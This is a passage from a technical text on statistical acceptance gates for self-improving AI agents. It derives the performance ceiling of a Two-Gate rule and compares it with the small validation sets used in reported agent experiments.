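In practice the evaluator has to estimate all three quantities. Cai and colleagues require the estimated repair to cover both the permitted harm and possible estimation errors. They call this a Two-Gate rule, but unlike the rule of the same name described earlier, it doesn't limit capacity. It needs fresh reference data after each adoption. If the error probabilities over all rounds sum to a fixed total, as in Statistical Gödel Machines and Sengupta's SEA, the guaranteed gains add up across rounds.

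The rule has a performance ceiling. On each $\mu$ between 0 and 1, an edit can add at most $1 - \mu(K)$, and this has to exceed the permitted harm plus the total allowance for error, $\varepsilon$. The rule can therefore accept nothing unless

$$\mu(K) < 1 - (1-Z)\,\delta - \varepsilon.$$

For pass-or-fail tasks, where $\mu(K) = 1 - Z$, this becomes $\mu(K) < (1-\varepsilon)/(1+\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the ceiling on $\mu(K)$ is about 86%. Even with perfect measurements, the ceiling is 95%, because the rule subtracts the maximum permitted loss for every candidate. An evaluator can raise the ceiling by measuring each candidate's actual losses and subtracting those instead.

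The measured experiments fall far short of this rule's requirements. In the held-out Terminal-Bench test, GPT-5.4 failed about 28% of tasks with the original harness, and the validation set had 10 tasks. With so few tasks, Hoeffding's bound implies that the error in the failure rate alone could be as large as 39 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the rule could not have accepted any new harness, even a perfect one. SkillCycle's edit, with seven gains and five losses on 48 test pairs, satisfies the basic condition because gains of 14.6 points exceed losses of 10.4. But the net gain is 4.2 points, while Hoeffding's radius for 48 paired differences is about 35.

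An edit that fails this condition may still be useful, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The chip-design agent gained 14 points on new tasks after a gate with only 20 validation tasks approved its changes. According to the theory, a gate with so few tasks cannot guarantee such a gain in advance.

An agent may also stop improving because it no longer proposes good edits. If each proposal has a 5% chance of meeting the requirements, ten independent proposals will include a good one only 40% of the time. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating this chance by testing extra proposals more thoroughly. The system needs more test cases if good edits are common but the gate rejects them, and a better way to generate edits if good ones are rare. Cai and colleagues also construct an example in which a real improvement leaves the agent unable to generate any further acceptable edit.
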